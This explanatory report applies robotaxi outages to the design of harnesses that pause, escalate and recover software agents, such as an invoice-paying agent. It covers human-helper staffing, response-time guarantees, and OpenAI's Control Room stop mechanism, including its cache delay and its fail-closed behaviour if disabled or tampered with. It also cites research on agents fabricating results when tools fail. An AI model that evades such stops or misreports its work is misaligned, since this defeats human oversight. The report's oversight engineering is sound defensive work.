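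The cause of the Wuhan stop is uncertain. Police called it a "system failure" and were still investigating the next day. A recorded message in one car attributed the stop to a "network issue", and Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a communication breakdown was the likeliest cause, according to Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Miller (2026), in *China's Autonomous Driving Permit Suspension*, an article for investors, blames a cloud failure but doesn't provide enough evidence to establish that cause. The article also reports that China stopped issuing new permits on 29 April.

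| Incident | Trigger | Stopping state | Cars | Duration | Harm | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, June 2022 | Lost contact with a server | Stopped in the street | Nearly 60 | About 90 minutes | Blocked traffic | Staff went out to move cars |
| Cruise, October 2023 | A crash that the software misread | Pulled over after first stopping | 1 | Seconds | Pedestrian dragged about 20 feet | Software recall, so that cars stay still after such a crash |
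| Waymo, December 2025 | Blackout, then a backlog of requests | Waiting at intersections and in lanes | 829 in the area, with 1,593 long stops | From 2 minutes to at least 40 | Delays to an ambulance, fire crews and public transport | Blackout regions, alerts, triage |
| Baidu, March 2026 | "System failure", possibly of communications | Stopped in lanes, some on ring roads | At least 100 | Half an hour or more | Blocked roads and stranded passengers, no injuries reported by police | Police and staff went to the scene, and service resumed |
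| Waymo, July 2026 | Crowds and road closures, then empty batteries | Idling in lanes and a parking area, then without power | Dozens | Several hours | Gridlock and trapped shuttle buses, no injuries reported | Towing and roadside crews |

### The overall safety record

None of this shows that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo told the March hearing that its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco. The company produced this figure itself and has an interest in the result, but a few evenings when cars stopped in traffic and nobody crashed would hardly change it.

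Crash statistics also leave out most of the harm in the table. If a stopped car makes an ambulance 40 minutes late, the patient may suffer, but no collision has occurred. A car can even improve its crash record by stopping whenever it is uncertain, while the harm from those stops falls on other people.

Averages also hide how failures cluster. During the blackout, Waymo's cars crossed more than four dark signals for every long stop they recorded, but that ratio doesn't show whether the stops happened together. Two fleets that each block 365 intersections a year have the same annual average, but if one blocks a single intersection every day and the other blocks all 365 on the evening of an earthquake, only the second could stop fire engines from crossing the city. In a news story carried by LexisNexis, Koopman similarly argues that a company that gets a blackout wrong should have to prove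 it can handle an earthquake.

In July 2026, the administrator of NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, wrote to the industry about a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers and called it a "functional insufficiency", according to Chang (2026) in *Executive Director's Report*. The letter named no company and imposed no new rule.

An operator of software agents should therefore report the share of runs that succeed, which describes a normal day, and the largest number of runs that were stopped at the same time, which shows how bad a day can get.

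### When one cause stops the whole fleet

Reliability engineers use the term *common-cause failure* for a single event that makes several components fail together. Plans based on averages fail when this happens. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and each needs human help 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, eight cars need help at once, and the chance that 20 or more do at a given moment is only about one in 4,000. A team that can help 20 cars at a time would almost always be large enough. But if a blackout raises each car's need for help to 20% of the time, an average of 160 cars need help at once, far more than the team can handle.

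Copies of a software agent have even more in common than robotaxis do. They may share a model, a model provider, a set of instructions, a login service and a bank. An update that makes the model misread one kind of invoice affects every copy on the same day. The designer should list everything the copies share and work out how many runs would stop if each item failed.

The harness should also detect when many stops have one cause. Suppose a company runs 40 copies of the invoice agent, one for each subsidiary, and the bank stops sending confirmations. Each copy then has a payment it can't confirm and asks a human about it. The accounts desk receives 40 questions that look unrelated, although it only needs to make one decision about the bank. If the harness groups reports by the service involved, it can present them as a single incident, hold all new payments and apply the decision to every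 copy.

Waymo's blackout regions work similarly, since one fact sent to the fleet replaces many separate requests. But if someone marks the wrong region or forgets to remove the mark, every car there acts on the same false information. A notice such as "bank confirmations are delayed" should therefore expire, as the agent's bank permission does, and the harness should record who issued it.

### Fallbacks that need the thing that failed

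In several of these fleets, the problem that triggered the fallback also undermined it. Cruise's staff needed a network connection to help cars that had lost theirs. In the blackout, Waymo's cars relied on remote assistants while hundreds of other cars needed them too. On 4 July, cars waiting for the road to clear used up the energy they needed to drive away.

Software agents can easily have the same weakness. A harness may call a second model to judge whether the first has failed, but if both come from the same provider, one outage disables both. An agent that loses access to the company's email can't use it to alert the operator, and a status mark in the ledger doesn't help if nobody can open the ledger.

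To find these dependencies, the designer can write down what each fallback needs and compare that with the list of things that might trigger it. For the invoice agent, the result might look like this:

| What fails | Fallback that fails with it | Fallback that still works |
|---|---|---|
| The model provider | A judge model from the same provider | Ordinary code that blocks new payments |
| The company network | An email to the operator | An outside service that raises an alarm when heartbeats stop |
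| The ledger database | A status mark in the ledger | A status page stored elsewhere |
| The accounts desk, which has too many questions | Another question to the accounts desk | A time limit, then a hold with no payment half done |

The last fallback should be a harness that can block writes and save its log without relying on the model, the network or a human.

Waiting may also use up the invoice agent's time limit, its budget for model calls and the time left on its bank permission. The harness should therefore start the final stop while the agent still has enough of each to finish the current unit. A car idling in traffic needs a similar threshold, so that it heads for a parking space while it still has enough charge to get there.

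### Stops that are safe for one but not for hundreds

Other drivers can go around a single robotaxi waiting at a dark traffic signal, but several waiting on the same street may leave no room to pass. Sam Gebler, president of the San Francisco firefighters' union, told KQED that when the first robotaxi in a line stops because it can't handle a situation, the ones behind it "turn into paperweights" and block the road.

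Agents can form a similar line. If all 40 copies of the invoice agent write to one group ledger and the first copy pauses while it holds the lock, the other 39 have to wait. Each waiting copy may report a timeout, although only the first copy has a fault. A human who answers the reports in the order they arrive could deal with 39 harmless cases before reaching the faulty one. The harness should release shared locks before any long wait and show which run is blocking the others so that somebody can free it first.

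A stopping state therefore needs a limit on how many runs can be in it at once. The company might allow three copies to wait for a human. If a fourth needs help, the harness starts no new batches for any copy, and copies that are still working finish their current invoice and then pause. The company loses some output if the four problems turn out to be unrelated, but this keeps the number of half-finished invoices within what the accounts desk can sort out.

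Stopping new work doesn't resolve work already in progress. In San Francisco, reports of blocked streets peaked in the two hours after Waymo suspended its service, because the cars were still on the road. When an operator suspends a fleet of agents, someone likewise has to account for every unfinished run, including its locks, unconfirmed payments and scheduled jobs.

Restarting the agents requires the same care. Waymo told its cars to park and then brought them back to its depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. If all 40 invoice agents resume as soon as the bank recovers, they may overload the bank again or send 40 new questions to the same desk. It is safer to restart one agent, check its first few payments against the bank's list, and then restart the others in small groups.

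## Arranging remote help that arrives in time

An operator who restarts agents in small groups still needs people to answer the agents' questions. Those people may be in another building or country, and they usually haven't watched the run. If they answer too late, the agent stays stopped where it was waiting, as many cars did in the San Francisco blackout. *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026) reports that emergency dispatchers waited up to 53 minutes for company help during that outage. Conklin lobbies for California's cities, which wanted stricter rules.

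### Advice, control and repair

The January 2026 draft of the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines two remote roles. A *remote assistant* gives a vehicle information, advice or a revised goal when it meets a situation it can't manage, and can also tell it to reach a minimal risk condition. A *remote driver* does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating in real time. If neither can move the car, someone has to go and drive or tow it away (*physical retrieval*).

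Each kind of help has a counterpart for software agents:

| Kind of help | For a car | For the invoice agent | What has to be working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | Someone confirms that the car may cross a dark intersection | An accountant says whether to pay an invoice that doesn't match the order | The car or agent itself, and a connection, which may be slow |
| Remote driving | Someone steers the car out of the traffic lane | An accountant takes over the agent's session and posts the missing ledger entry | A fast connection for the car, or the agent's tools and logins |
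| Physical retrieval | A technician drives or tows the car away | Someone phones the bank to trace payment 121, or an administrator removes a stuck lock | Neither the connection nor the agent |

An invoice agent whose bank login has expired is much like the Cruise cars that lost contact with their server, because an accountant's answer is useless until somebody restores the login. The harness should therefore match the help to the fault. For example, it should send a stuck database lock straight to the database administrator rather than to the accountants.

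A remote helper who takes control needs to meet stricter requirements than one who only gives advice. Senate Bill 1246, a California law signed in September 2026, will require remote drivers to be in the United States and to hold a licence valid in California for the class of vehicle they drive, according to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). By the same reasoning, an accountant who takes over an agent's session should have permission to make the agent's payments by hand.

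The harness should also log whatever the accountant does in that session. Suppose the accountant pays invoice 121 through the bank's website, but the log contains only the agent's unconfirmed request. When the agent resumes, the harness checks the bank for a payment with its own label, finds none and pays the invoice a second time.

### What the helper can see and order

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the staff who answer emergency calls about a driverless car to have "situational awareness" of that car, so a call centre that only takes messages would not qualify. The link between the car and the company must carry the car's location and status. The company must monitor the link continuously, use a redundant network, and describe what the car can still do if the link fails.

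An accountant helping the invoice agent needs the handover record, the exact question, the permitted answers, the time left and a statement of what the harness will do if nobody replies. The evidence should come directly from the bank and the ledger, not from the agent's summary.

A helper who understands the problem also needs the power to act on it. California's regulation requires the company to have remote staff who can immobilise the car, let an emergency official move it, or make it move as the official directs. It doesn't require the person who answers the phone to have these powers, so a company could answer a call on time but then have to transfer it. An invoice desk can avoid such transfers by listing in advance what each person may decide. An accountant might be allowed to mark payment 121 as paid, set the invoice aside or stop the batch, but need a second person to accept a supplier's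 new account number.

A remote assistant only advises, so the system may reject the advice. Smith thinks the automated driving industry has paid too little attention to this problem. Rejecting advice can be right, for example when an accountant reading an outdated list tells the agent to resend payment 121 just after the bank's confirmation has arrived. The harness should refuse that instruction.

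A silent refusal leaves the accountant thinking the matter is closed while the agent keeps waiting. The harness should reply at once with the reason and the remaining options. After a second refusal, it should stop asking and either hand control to a human or move to a planned stopping state. Orders to hold or stop should skip these checks and take effect without the model's agreement.

### Understanding a run that nobody watched

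People need time to understand a situation they join partway through. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, the viewers placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judged their relative speeds. They placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgement of speed was still improving at 20 seconds.

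The time needed also varies widely between people. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control when there was no emergency, which took them between about 2 and 26 seconds. The 10 seconds that Regulation 157 allows before a car may begin its stop would have been too short for the slowest.

These experiments involved drivers and traffic, so the figures don't apply to someone reading the record of an invoice run, who will probably need minutes. But the order may be the same: drivers saw where things were before they could judge how those things were changing. An accountant may quickly see that 120 invoices are paid but overlook the job that will retry payment 121 at 18:00. The harness should therefore show whatever will happen next, with its time, at the top of the screen.

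Some helpers approve a request without examining it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people do a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed more of the events it failed to point out. They also followed its wrong recommendations even when reliable instruments in front of them showed otherwise.

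Frequent interruptions make careless answers more likely. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of drug-safety warnings in hospital software and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Overriding was often correct because many of the warnings were irrelevant to the patient, but a doctor who dismisses irrelevant warnings all day may also dismiss a relevant one.

A company can't detect unread approvals from the approval record alone. If only 2 of every 100 requests should be refused, an accountant who approves everything unread will be right 98% of the time. The company can test for this by occasionally adding a request it knows is wrong, with the payment disabled, and counting how many of these the accountants catch. It can also ask accountants to type in a fact instead of clicking, such as the bank's reference for payment 121, so that they must at least look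 for it.

### Staffing an ordinary hour

Careful answers take longer, so other agents wait longer for help. Suppose a large fleet of agents sends 100 requests an hour to eight helpers, who each take 3 minutes per request. Together the helpers can answer 160 requests an hour, and on average only five are busy. Some agents still wait because requests sometimes arrive close together.

The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out how often this happens while studying telephone exchanges. In the formula now called Erlang C, *n* is the number of helpers and *a* is the average number of helpers the work keeps busy, here 100 × 3/60 = 5. The chance that a new request finds every helper busy is

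*C* = *X* / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ⁿ⁻¹/(*n* − 1)! + *X*), where *X* = (*a*ⁿ/*n*!) × *n*/(*n* − *a*).

With *n* = 8 and *a* = 5, *X* is 25.8 and the other terms add up to 128.6, so *C* is 25.8/154.5, or about 17%. If each answer takes *s* seconds on average, the mean wait is *Cs*/(*n* − *a*). For *s* = 180, that is 0.167 × 180/3, or 10 seconds, including the 83% of requests that don't wait. The chance of waiting longer than *t* seconds is *C* × *e*^(−(*n* − *a*)*t*/*s*), which is about 10% for 30 seconds.

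Small changes have large effects:

| Arrangement | Mean wait | Share waiting over 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Eight helpers, 3 minutes per answer | 10 s | 10% |
| Seven helpers | 29 s | 23% |
| Nine helpers | 4 s | 4% |
| Eight helpers, 4 minutes per answer | 96 s | 45% |
| One answer in five fails, and the agent asks again | 43 s | 31% |
| Two separate teams of four, each with half the requests | 38 s | 25% |

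One extra minute of checking makes the mean wait almost ten times as long. A company that wants its accountants to read the evidence therefore has to pay for more of them; two more would bring the mean wait back to about 13 seconds. Rejected advice can also add to the wait by sending the same question back into the queue. Splitting the team by subject makes agents wait for one group while people in the other are idle, so it is worthwhile only if specialists answer much faster or better.

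The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that answer times follow an exponential distribution (many short and a few long), and that helpers take requests in order of arrival. It also assumes that no agent gives up and no helper takes a break. Independence is the most dangerous of these assumptions. An operator should treat the results as a first estimate and compare them with its own records.

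### When a shared event multiplies the requests

Suppose the bank stops sending confirmations and requests rise from 100 to 1,000 an hour. The helpers can still answer only 160 an hour, so the queue grows by 840 an hour and reaches about 420 requests after half an hour. If no new requests arrived, the team would need more than 2.6 hours to clear the queue. If requests return to the usual 100 an hour, the team can clear only 60 an hour from the backlog, which takes seven hours.

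This estimate treats the queue as a steady flow and leaves out the few requests already waiting. It also assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate as more agents get stuck. But an agent waiting for help sends no new requests, so the queue can never be longer than the fleet. Allowing for this, about 330 agents in a fleet of 1,000 that each ask for help once an hour would be stuck after half an hour.

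Hiring enough people for such an event is rarely practical. Handling 1,000 requests an hour would keep 50 helpers constantly busy, but 45 of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. People on call help only if they can start quickly. If a reserve team took 20 minutes to start, about 280 requests would already be waiting.

Grouping requests by cause, as in the example of the 40 subsidiaries, takes much less work. If 950 of the 1,000 hourly requests are about the bank's missing confirmations, one decision can settle all 950. That leaves the team 51 matters an hour, well within its capacity. A mistake would affect 950 agents, however, so a second person should confirm the decision, and the harness should try it on a few agents first.

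Triage, or sorting the remaining requests by urgency, gets urgent requests answered sooner but doesn't increase the total number of answers. In the example, a request that arrives after half an hour waits 2.6 hours if the team works in order of arrival. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 hourly requests are urgent and each goes to the next free helper. With eight busy helpers, one becomes free every 22.5 seconds on average, and an urgent request waits about 33 seconds, even with hundreds of others in the queue.

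Triage stops working if every agent marks its own request as urgent. The harness should set the priority from facts such as a payment deadline or a lock that other agents need. Smith has seen inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests across the automated driving industry, and notes that treating each car as independent makes it hard to free blocked cars in the right order.

Limiting the number of running agents reduces the number of help requests. If each agent asks once an hour during a bank failure, eight helpers can barely keep up with 160 agents, but with 100 agents the waits return to normal. A permanent limit of 100 would leave most of a larger fleet idle on ordinary days, so the harness should impose the limit only when the queue passes a set length.

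An early version of Senate Bill 1246 instead required at least one remote driver or assistant for every three vehicles. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that a fixed ratio ignores measures such as requests per hour. The objection is right for an ordinary day, because Erlang's formula depends on the rate of requests, not the size of the fleet.

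Fleet size does matter, though, when nearly every car requests help at once. Under the ratio, a fleet of 800 cars would have 267 helpers, who could reach every car in about nine minutes at 3 minutes per answer. Employing that many would be expensive, and grouping might solve the problem with eight people. The law as passed requires enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, according to CalMatters, but that doesn't guarantee enough people to handle them.

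### A safe default when nobody answers

However well a company staffs its desk, some requests will reach their time limit without an answer, so each kind of question needs its own default. Silence should never count as approval. If a supplier's account number has changed, for example, the default should be not to pay. But doing nothing isn't always safe, so an agent that has switched off a database's backups should switch them back on by default.

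A default also keeps the queue from growing without limit. If the harness withdraws each request after ten minutes, the backlog clears within ten minutes of the event's end instead of taking hours, but about five in six requests during the event end in the default. Somebody still has to deal with those invoices later, so the default must leave them in a state that is safe overnight or over a weekend.

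OpenAI uses such a default for its own models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company halts a flagged process if its staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. That limit would be far too long for an agent that pays an invoice every 20 seconds, because it could make 90 payments before the time ran out. The harness for such an agent should hold all payments before it asks for help.

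### Writing a response-time guarantee

A promise to respond "promptly" can't be checked. A response-time guarantee has to state when the clock starts, what share of cases it covers, under what conditions it applies and what follows if the helpers miss it. For the invoice agent, it might read:

> At all hours, an accountant with authority to decide will start work on 95% of each calendar month's requests within two minutes of the harness sending them. If nobody has decided within ten minutes, the harness applies the default for that question. If the monthly share falls below 95%, the operator starts no new batches until it has found the cause and added staff or reduced the number of agents.

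Response time is measured here from when the harness sends the request, so it includes time in the queue but not time spent detecting the problem. Suppose a monitor takes 60 seconds to notice a fault, a helper answers after 30 seconds and needs 3 minutes to decide, and the harness takes 35 seconds to carry out the decision. The desk can report a 30-second response, even though just over five minutes have passed since the fault. An agent that kept paying one invoice every 20 seconds would have made about 15 more payments in that time.

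The percentile is more informative than an average, which can look good while a few agents wait for hours. But a monthly percentile can still hide a bad evening. At 100 requests an hour, the desk receives about 72,000 in a 30-day month, and normally about 2% of them wait longer than two minutes. The half-hour surge and the seven hours of backlog after it would add roughly 1,200 late answers. The desk would still have answered about 96% of the month's requests within two minutes and kept its promise.

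To prevent this, the operator can add a target that must be met every hour, such as 80% of requests answered within two minutes. The ten-minute default also helps because it applies to each request rather than to an average.

Conditions can remove most of a guarantee's value. If the guarantee excluded hours with more than 160 requests, it would not apply on the evening when the company needs it most. The desk's manager might want this exclusion because nobody can promise to answer an unlimited number of requests, but it is better to keep the guarantee during those hours and limit it to urgent and grouped requests. The harness then applies the default to the rest.

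The consequence of late help should lead the operator to fix the problem. A small refund to the user does little for a supplier whose money is late, and the operator may find refunds cheaper than hiring people. Stopping new batches gives the operator a reason to act and also reduces the number of requests.

### California's limits and OpenAI's 35 seconds

Real commitments differ on all of these points:

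| Commitment | When the clock starts | Limit | What must happen by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, emergency phone line | An emergency official calls | 30 seconds | Remote staff with situational awareness answer |
| California, voice link in the car | An official asks for help through it | 30 seconds | The official reaches such staff |
| California, area closure | The company receives the official's message | 2 minutes | The company tells its fleet to leave or avoid the area |
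| California, Senate Bill 1246, from July 2028 | Officials ask for a technician | 30 minutes | The car no longer blocks emergency crews |
| OpenAI, Control Room | Someone or something decides to stop or pause a job | 35 seconds | The model's output stops |

The first three limits come from the California DMV's adopted text, which required manufacturers, from 1 July 2026, to certify that they meet them. They cover level 4 and 5 vehicles that weigh less than 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) fully loaded. The phone line must be available whenever a vehicle is on a public road. The text allows no late answers, even during a blackout, so it is much stricter than the invoice desk's 95%. A 53-minute wait would be more than a hundred times the limit.

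The two-minute limit applies only to issuing the instruction for vehicles to detour or leave the area. The regulation sets no deadline for the cars to be gone, although FOX 11's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* reports that the company must make them detour or leave within two minutes. A car stuck behind other traffic could receive the instruction on time and stay where it is. A fire crew needs a clear street, so a better guarantee would also include a deadline for emptying the area.

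The penalties are less specific than the time limits. FOX 11 notes that the rules in force since July 2026 set no particular fines for companies that collect citations. The DMV's main power under its regulations is to suspend or revoke a company's permit. Suspension is a severe penalty for one late phone call, so a regulator may hesitate to impose it.

Under Senate Bill 1246, from July 2028, a company may have to pay up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks an ambulance, a fire engine or the police for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician, and up to $5,000 for other violations, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*. A city or county can sue the company and keep any penalty the court imposes.

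In August, before the bill passed, Conklin described the penalty as applying when a car blocks emergency crews for over 30 minutes, without mentioning that the clock starts when they request a technician. If a car blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes, but the crew spends the first 15 trying to reach the company by phone before asking for a technician, only 25 minutes count and the larger fine doesn't apply. So emergency crews will have a reason to ask for a technician immediately, even if a phone call might have been enough.

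The law requires companies to dispatch technicians immediately but leaves their arrival time to guidelines, which the DMV must adopt by July 2028. The early version set a ten-minute limit. Reason Foundation objected that this ignored geography and traffic. The objection has some merit, because in a blackout the technician may be stuck in the same jam as the car. But a limit that allows for traffic still needs an upper bound, or it won't constrain companies when many cars stop at once.

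Companies will also have to tell cities immediately about any fleet-wide failure that may obstruct traffic or emergency crews, and send technicians to cars they can't recover remotely. According to CalMatters, they will report their response times to the DMV every quarter, and the DMV will publish summary figures. Waymo left its response times out of its account of the December blackout, so these reports could give outsiders their first regular evidence of how long help takes.

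A different California law of September 2026 sets a much softer limit. Large businesses must make a good-faith effort to connect a customer to a human within 15 minutes of a request, or else schedule an appointment, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026). That may be enough for a billing question, but an appointment the next day would be too late for someone whose agent is sending money to the wrong account.

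OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. This figure measures the machine's speed rather than a human's. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains the mechanism in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). A monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop. The next time that job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

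On this account, timing starts when Control Room receives the order, so it excludes the time needed to notice the problem and decide what to do. If an alert goes to staff who use the whole 30 minutes that eWeek describes, the job may run for 30 minutes and 35 seconds, and making the final step instant would hardly change the total. The monitors can also pause a job directly when the risk is high enough, which removes the human delay.

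With the same kind of stop, the invoice agent could make one or two more payments in 35 seconds, and a request already at the bank would still go through. The guarantee for such an agent should therefore specify when the last external effect can occur, not just when the model's output stops.

If Control Room itself breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the system refuses every request for model output until the service is restored. This prevents anyone from escaping a stop by disabling the control, but it also means one fault can halt every connected job at once. 凤凰网 reports that the arrangement covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while the company's public services have separate means of shutting down. Interrupting a research job mostly wastes time and computing power. For agents that move money or customer data, the same design is safe only if the harness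 can finish or secure the current unit of work without the model.

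## Testing whether recovery works

The code that secures a half-finished unit without the model rarely runs in normal operation, so a defect can go unnoticed until the company needs that code. The company therefore has to cause failures on purpose and measure what follows. An agent's score on ordinary tasks is a poor measure of recovery, because an agent that completes 99% of its batches may still recover badly from every interruption in the other 1%.

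### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Recovery success rate | Interrupted runs that reach a correct final state, divided by all interrupted runs |
| Time to recover | Time from the fault until the work is in a correct state |
| Work lost | Completed units that somebody has to do again |
| Duplicated effects | Effects that happened more than once |
| Orphaned effects | Effects that happened but are missing from the agent's records |
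| Cost | Extra computing, delay and staff time, including on runs that never fail |

Xu counts a recovery as successful only if a restart reaches the correct final state without an operator. That is too strict for the invoice agent if the bank doesn't support idempotency keys, because asking a human about payment 121 is then the correct result. The company should count automatic recoveries, correct handovers and failures separately.

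A test should measure recovery time from when the fault occurs. In 138 recoveries that Xu timed, the median was 0.28 seconds on a Linux machine and 1.09 seconds on a Windows machine, but the timing started when recovery began, so these figures exclude the time needed to notice the crash.

Engineers set targets for two of these measures. A *recovery-time objective* is the longest acceptable time between a failure and the return of the service. A *recovery-point objective* is the largest acceptable loss of recent work or data, usually expressed as a period of time. AWS advises setting a recovery-time objective for each kind of failure and comparing it with actual recovery times.

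The invoice agent's payment deadlines limit how long recovery can take. Invoice 130 is due at 17:00, and invoices 121 to 130 take 200 seconds at 20 seconds each, so the run must resume by about 16:56. If it fails at 16:30, the company has 26 minutes to notice, settle payment 121 and restart the run.

The recovery point objective depends on what the company might lose. Redoing a few unsent drafts does little harm, but losing the record of a payment can cause the company to pay twice. If the harness copies its log to a backup server once a minute and the main server is destroyed, up to three payments can be missing from the copy. The objective for the payment log should therefore be zero, which means the harness contacts the bank only after the backup server confirms that it has saved the record of the intended payment.

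Researchers have seldom measured recovery in agents that keep information between sessions. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on such agents by the operations they cover. Of these, 269 covered retrieving stored information and 200 covered writing it, but only 27 offered any way to roll back decisions that the stored information had affected. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required. The count of 27 is approximate because the collection isn't exhaustive and a blind second coding of 236 works gave an agreement of 0.82 on these labels. But the team searched specifically for work on rollback, so it probably didn't miss a large literature.

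### Interrupting the invoice run on purpose

*Fault injection* means causing a chosen fault at a chosen moment. To test the invoice agent this way, the company needs a test bank that keeps its own list of payments, a switch that kills the harness at named points, and a relay between the harness and the bank that can delay or drop messages. After each crash, the tester restarts the harness and compares the bank's list, the ledger and the sent emails. The tester can't use the harness's log as the correct record, because the company is testing the log too.

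| Where the harness crashes | State at that moment | Expected result after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Before the payment request leaves | The log has an intention, and the bank has nothing | The harness finds no payment at the bank and sends the saved request |
| After the bank has paid, before the receipt arrives | The bank has a payment, and the log has no confirmation | The harness finds the payment by its label and records it |
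| While the bank is still processing the request | The bank's list doesn't yet show the payment | The harness repeats the request with the same label, and the bank pays once |
| After the receipt, before the ledger entry | The log has a confirmation, and the ledger has nothing | The harness posts the entry without contacting the bank again |
| After the ledger entry, before the email | The bank and the ledger agree, and the supplier has heard nothing | The harness sends one email |
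| During a refund, after the bank has made it | The bank has a refund, and the log has no confirmation | The harness finds the refund by its label and doesn't request another |

The first five tests should each end with one payment, one ledger entry and one email. The refund test needs a planted mistake, such as a duplicate payment of invoice 90, and should end with one refund and a ledger that shows both the mistake and the correction. If the bank refuses the refund, the harness should mark it as unresolved and call a human.

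If the bank doesn't support labels and a request may already have been sent, the test should instead expect the harness to set the invoice aside for a human. In every test, the tester should also check for leftovers, such as a ledger lock or the retry job scheduled for 18:00. Each test also needs a second version in which the harness crashes again during recovery.

Xu ran a similar plan on a harness that appends alerts, updates support tickets and moves cases from one state to another. The inputs were 96 responses that models had already produced for 24 cases, so every version of the harness received the same requests. The full version logs each intention, uses labels that the receiving service recognises, and asks that service what happened after a crash. Xu then removed parts of it:

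| Version | Repeated effects | Orphaned effects | Outcomes the harness couldn't determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 of 200 | 0 of 170 | 0 of 100 |
| Without asking the service after a crash | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Without the log of actions | 0 of 300 | 170 of 170 | 0 of 100 |
| Each of three simpler versions | 117 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 34 of 100 |

The totals differ because not every fault applies to every measure. A company that tested only for double payments would pass the version that never queries the service, even though that version couldn't determine after any of these crashes whether its action had taken effect.

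In a follow-up test with lost or delayed replies, the simpler versions repeated every alert and every ticket update but never a case transition, because the service accepts a transition only from the right starting state. Results for payments, ledger entries and emails therefore need separate counts, because an average could look acceptable even if every interrupted email went out twice.

The full version handled about one seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. That hardly matters for an agent that pays three invoices a minute, since even the slower of Xu's two machines handled three actions a second. A more serious problem appeared when Xu prevented the harness from saving its evidence files. The harness would not mark an action as complete without evidence, so 75 of 100 actions were left unresolved. The invoice plan should therefore also include a full disk on the log server.

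### Checking that the fault happened

An agent can also pass a recovery test because the planned fault never occurred. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, planned a fault for each of 2,100 runs, but in 118 the agent never made the call that would have triggered it. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, found 55 such runs among 450. Excluding those 55 runs raised the measured loss of quality from 60% to 67%.

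Xu had to repeat a whole group of tests because the records didn't prove that the test equipment had dropped or delayed the reply. The injector in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) avoids this problem by writing each fault it causes to a separate record. The tester should discard and replace any run without such an entry.

Testers also need to run the same task with the test equipment in place but no injected fault, because agents sometimes fail without one. Iannillo and colleagues paired every faulted run with a fault-free run and confirmed that the equipment alone made no significant difference.

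### Absent helpers, broken networks and whole fleets

Most of the tests so far assume that everything except the harness still works. To test an absent helper, the company sends a question about payment 121 and leaves it unanswered. After ten minutes the harness should apply the default, release the ledger lock and write the handover record. An accountant then replies "send it again" two minutes too late, after the test bank has made the payment, and the harness should refuse.

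For the network, the tester should cut one connection at a time:

- **To the bank:** the harness starts no new payments and marks any payment in progress as unknown.
- **To the log:** the harness starts no payment at all, because it can't record the intention.
- **To the operator:** the outside service that listens for heartbeats raises the alarm.

Blocking only the replies is a harder test than cutting the connection, because requests still reach the bank. An outage longer than five minutes also tests whether the harness gets a new bank permission before it continues.

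Random faults rarely make a whole fleet fail together. *MA-Mesh* (2026) kills agents in the middle of a task and corrupts their messages, but draws the faults for each agent separately. If each of 40 copies of an invoice agent had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least half would fail in the same test would be less than one in a billion. To test a fleet-wide failure, the tester has to create a shared cause, for example by withholding the bank's confirmations from all 40 copies. The accounts desk should then receive one incident instead of 40 questions, and no copy should start a new batch once a fourth needs help.

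AWS warns that recovery mechanisms can work individually but fail in combination. The plan should therefore include pairs of faults that are likely to coincide, such as a bank outage on a public holiday when nobody is at the accounts desk.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the harness recovers correctly in all of *n* independent trials. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

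*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

If recovery succeeds in all 300 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1%, so an operator with 1,000 interruptions a year could still see about ten failed recoveries. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

The limit applies only to the mixture of faults in the trials. If the company divides 300 trials equally among the six crash points in the table, each point gets 50, and the limit for any one of them is about 6%. The trials give no limit for faults that nobody injected. The result also applies only to the version of the system tested, so the company needs to run new trials if the model or the bank interface changes.

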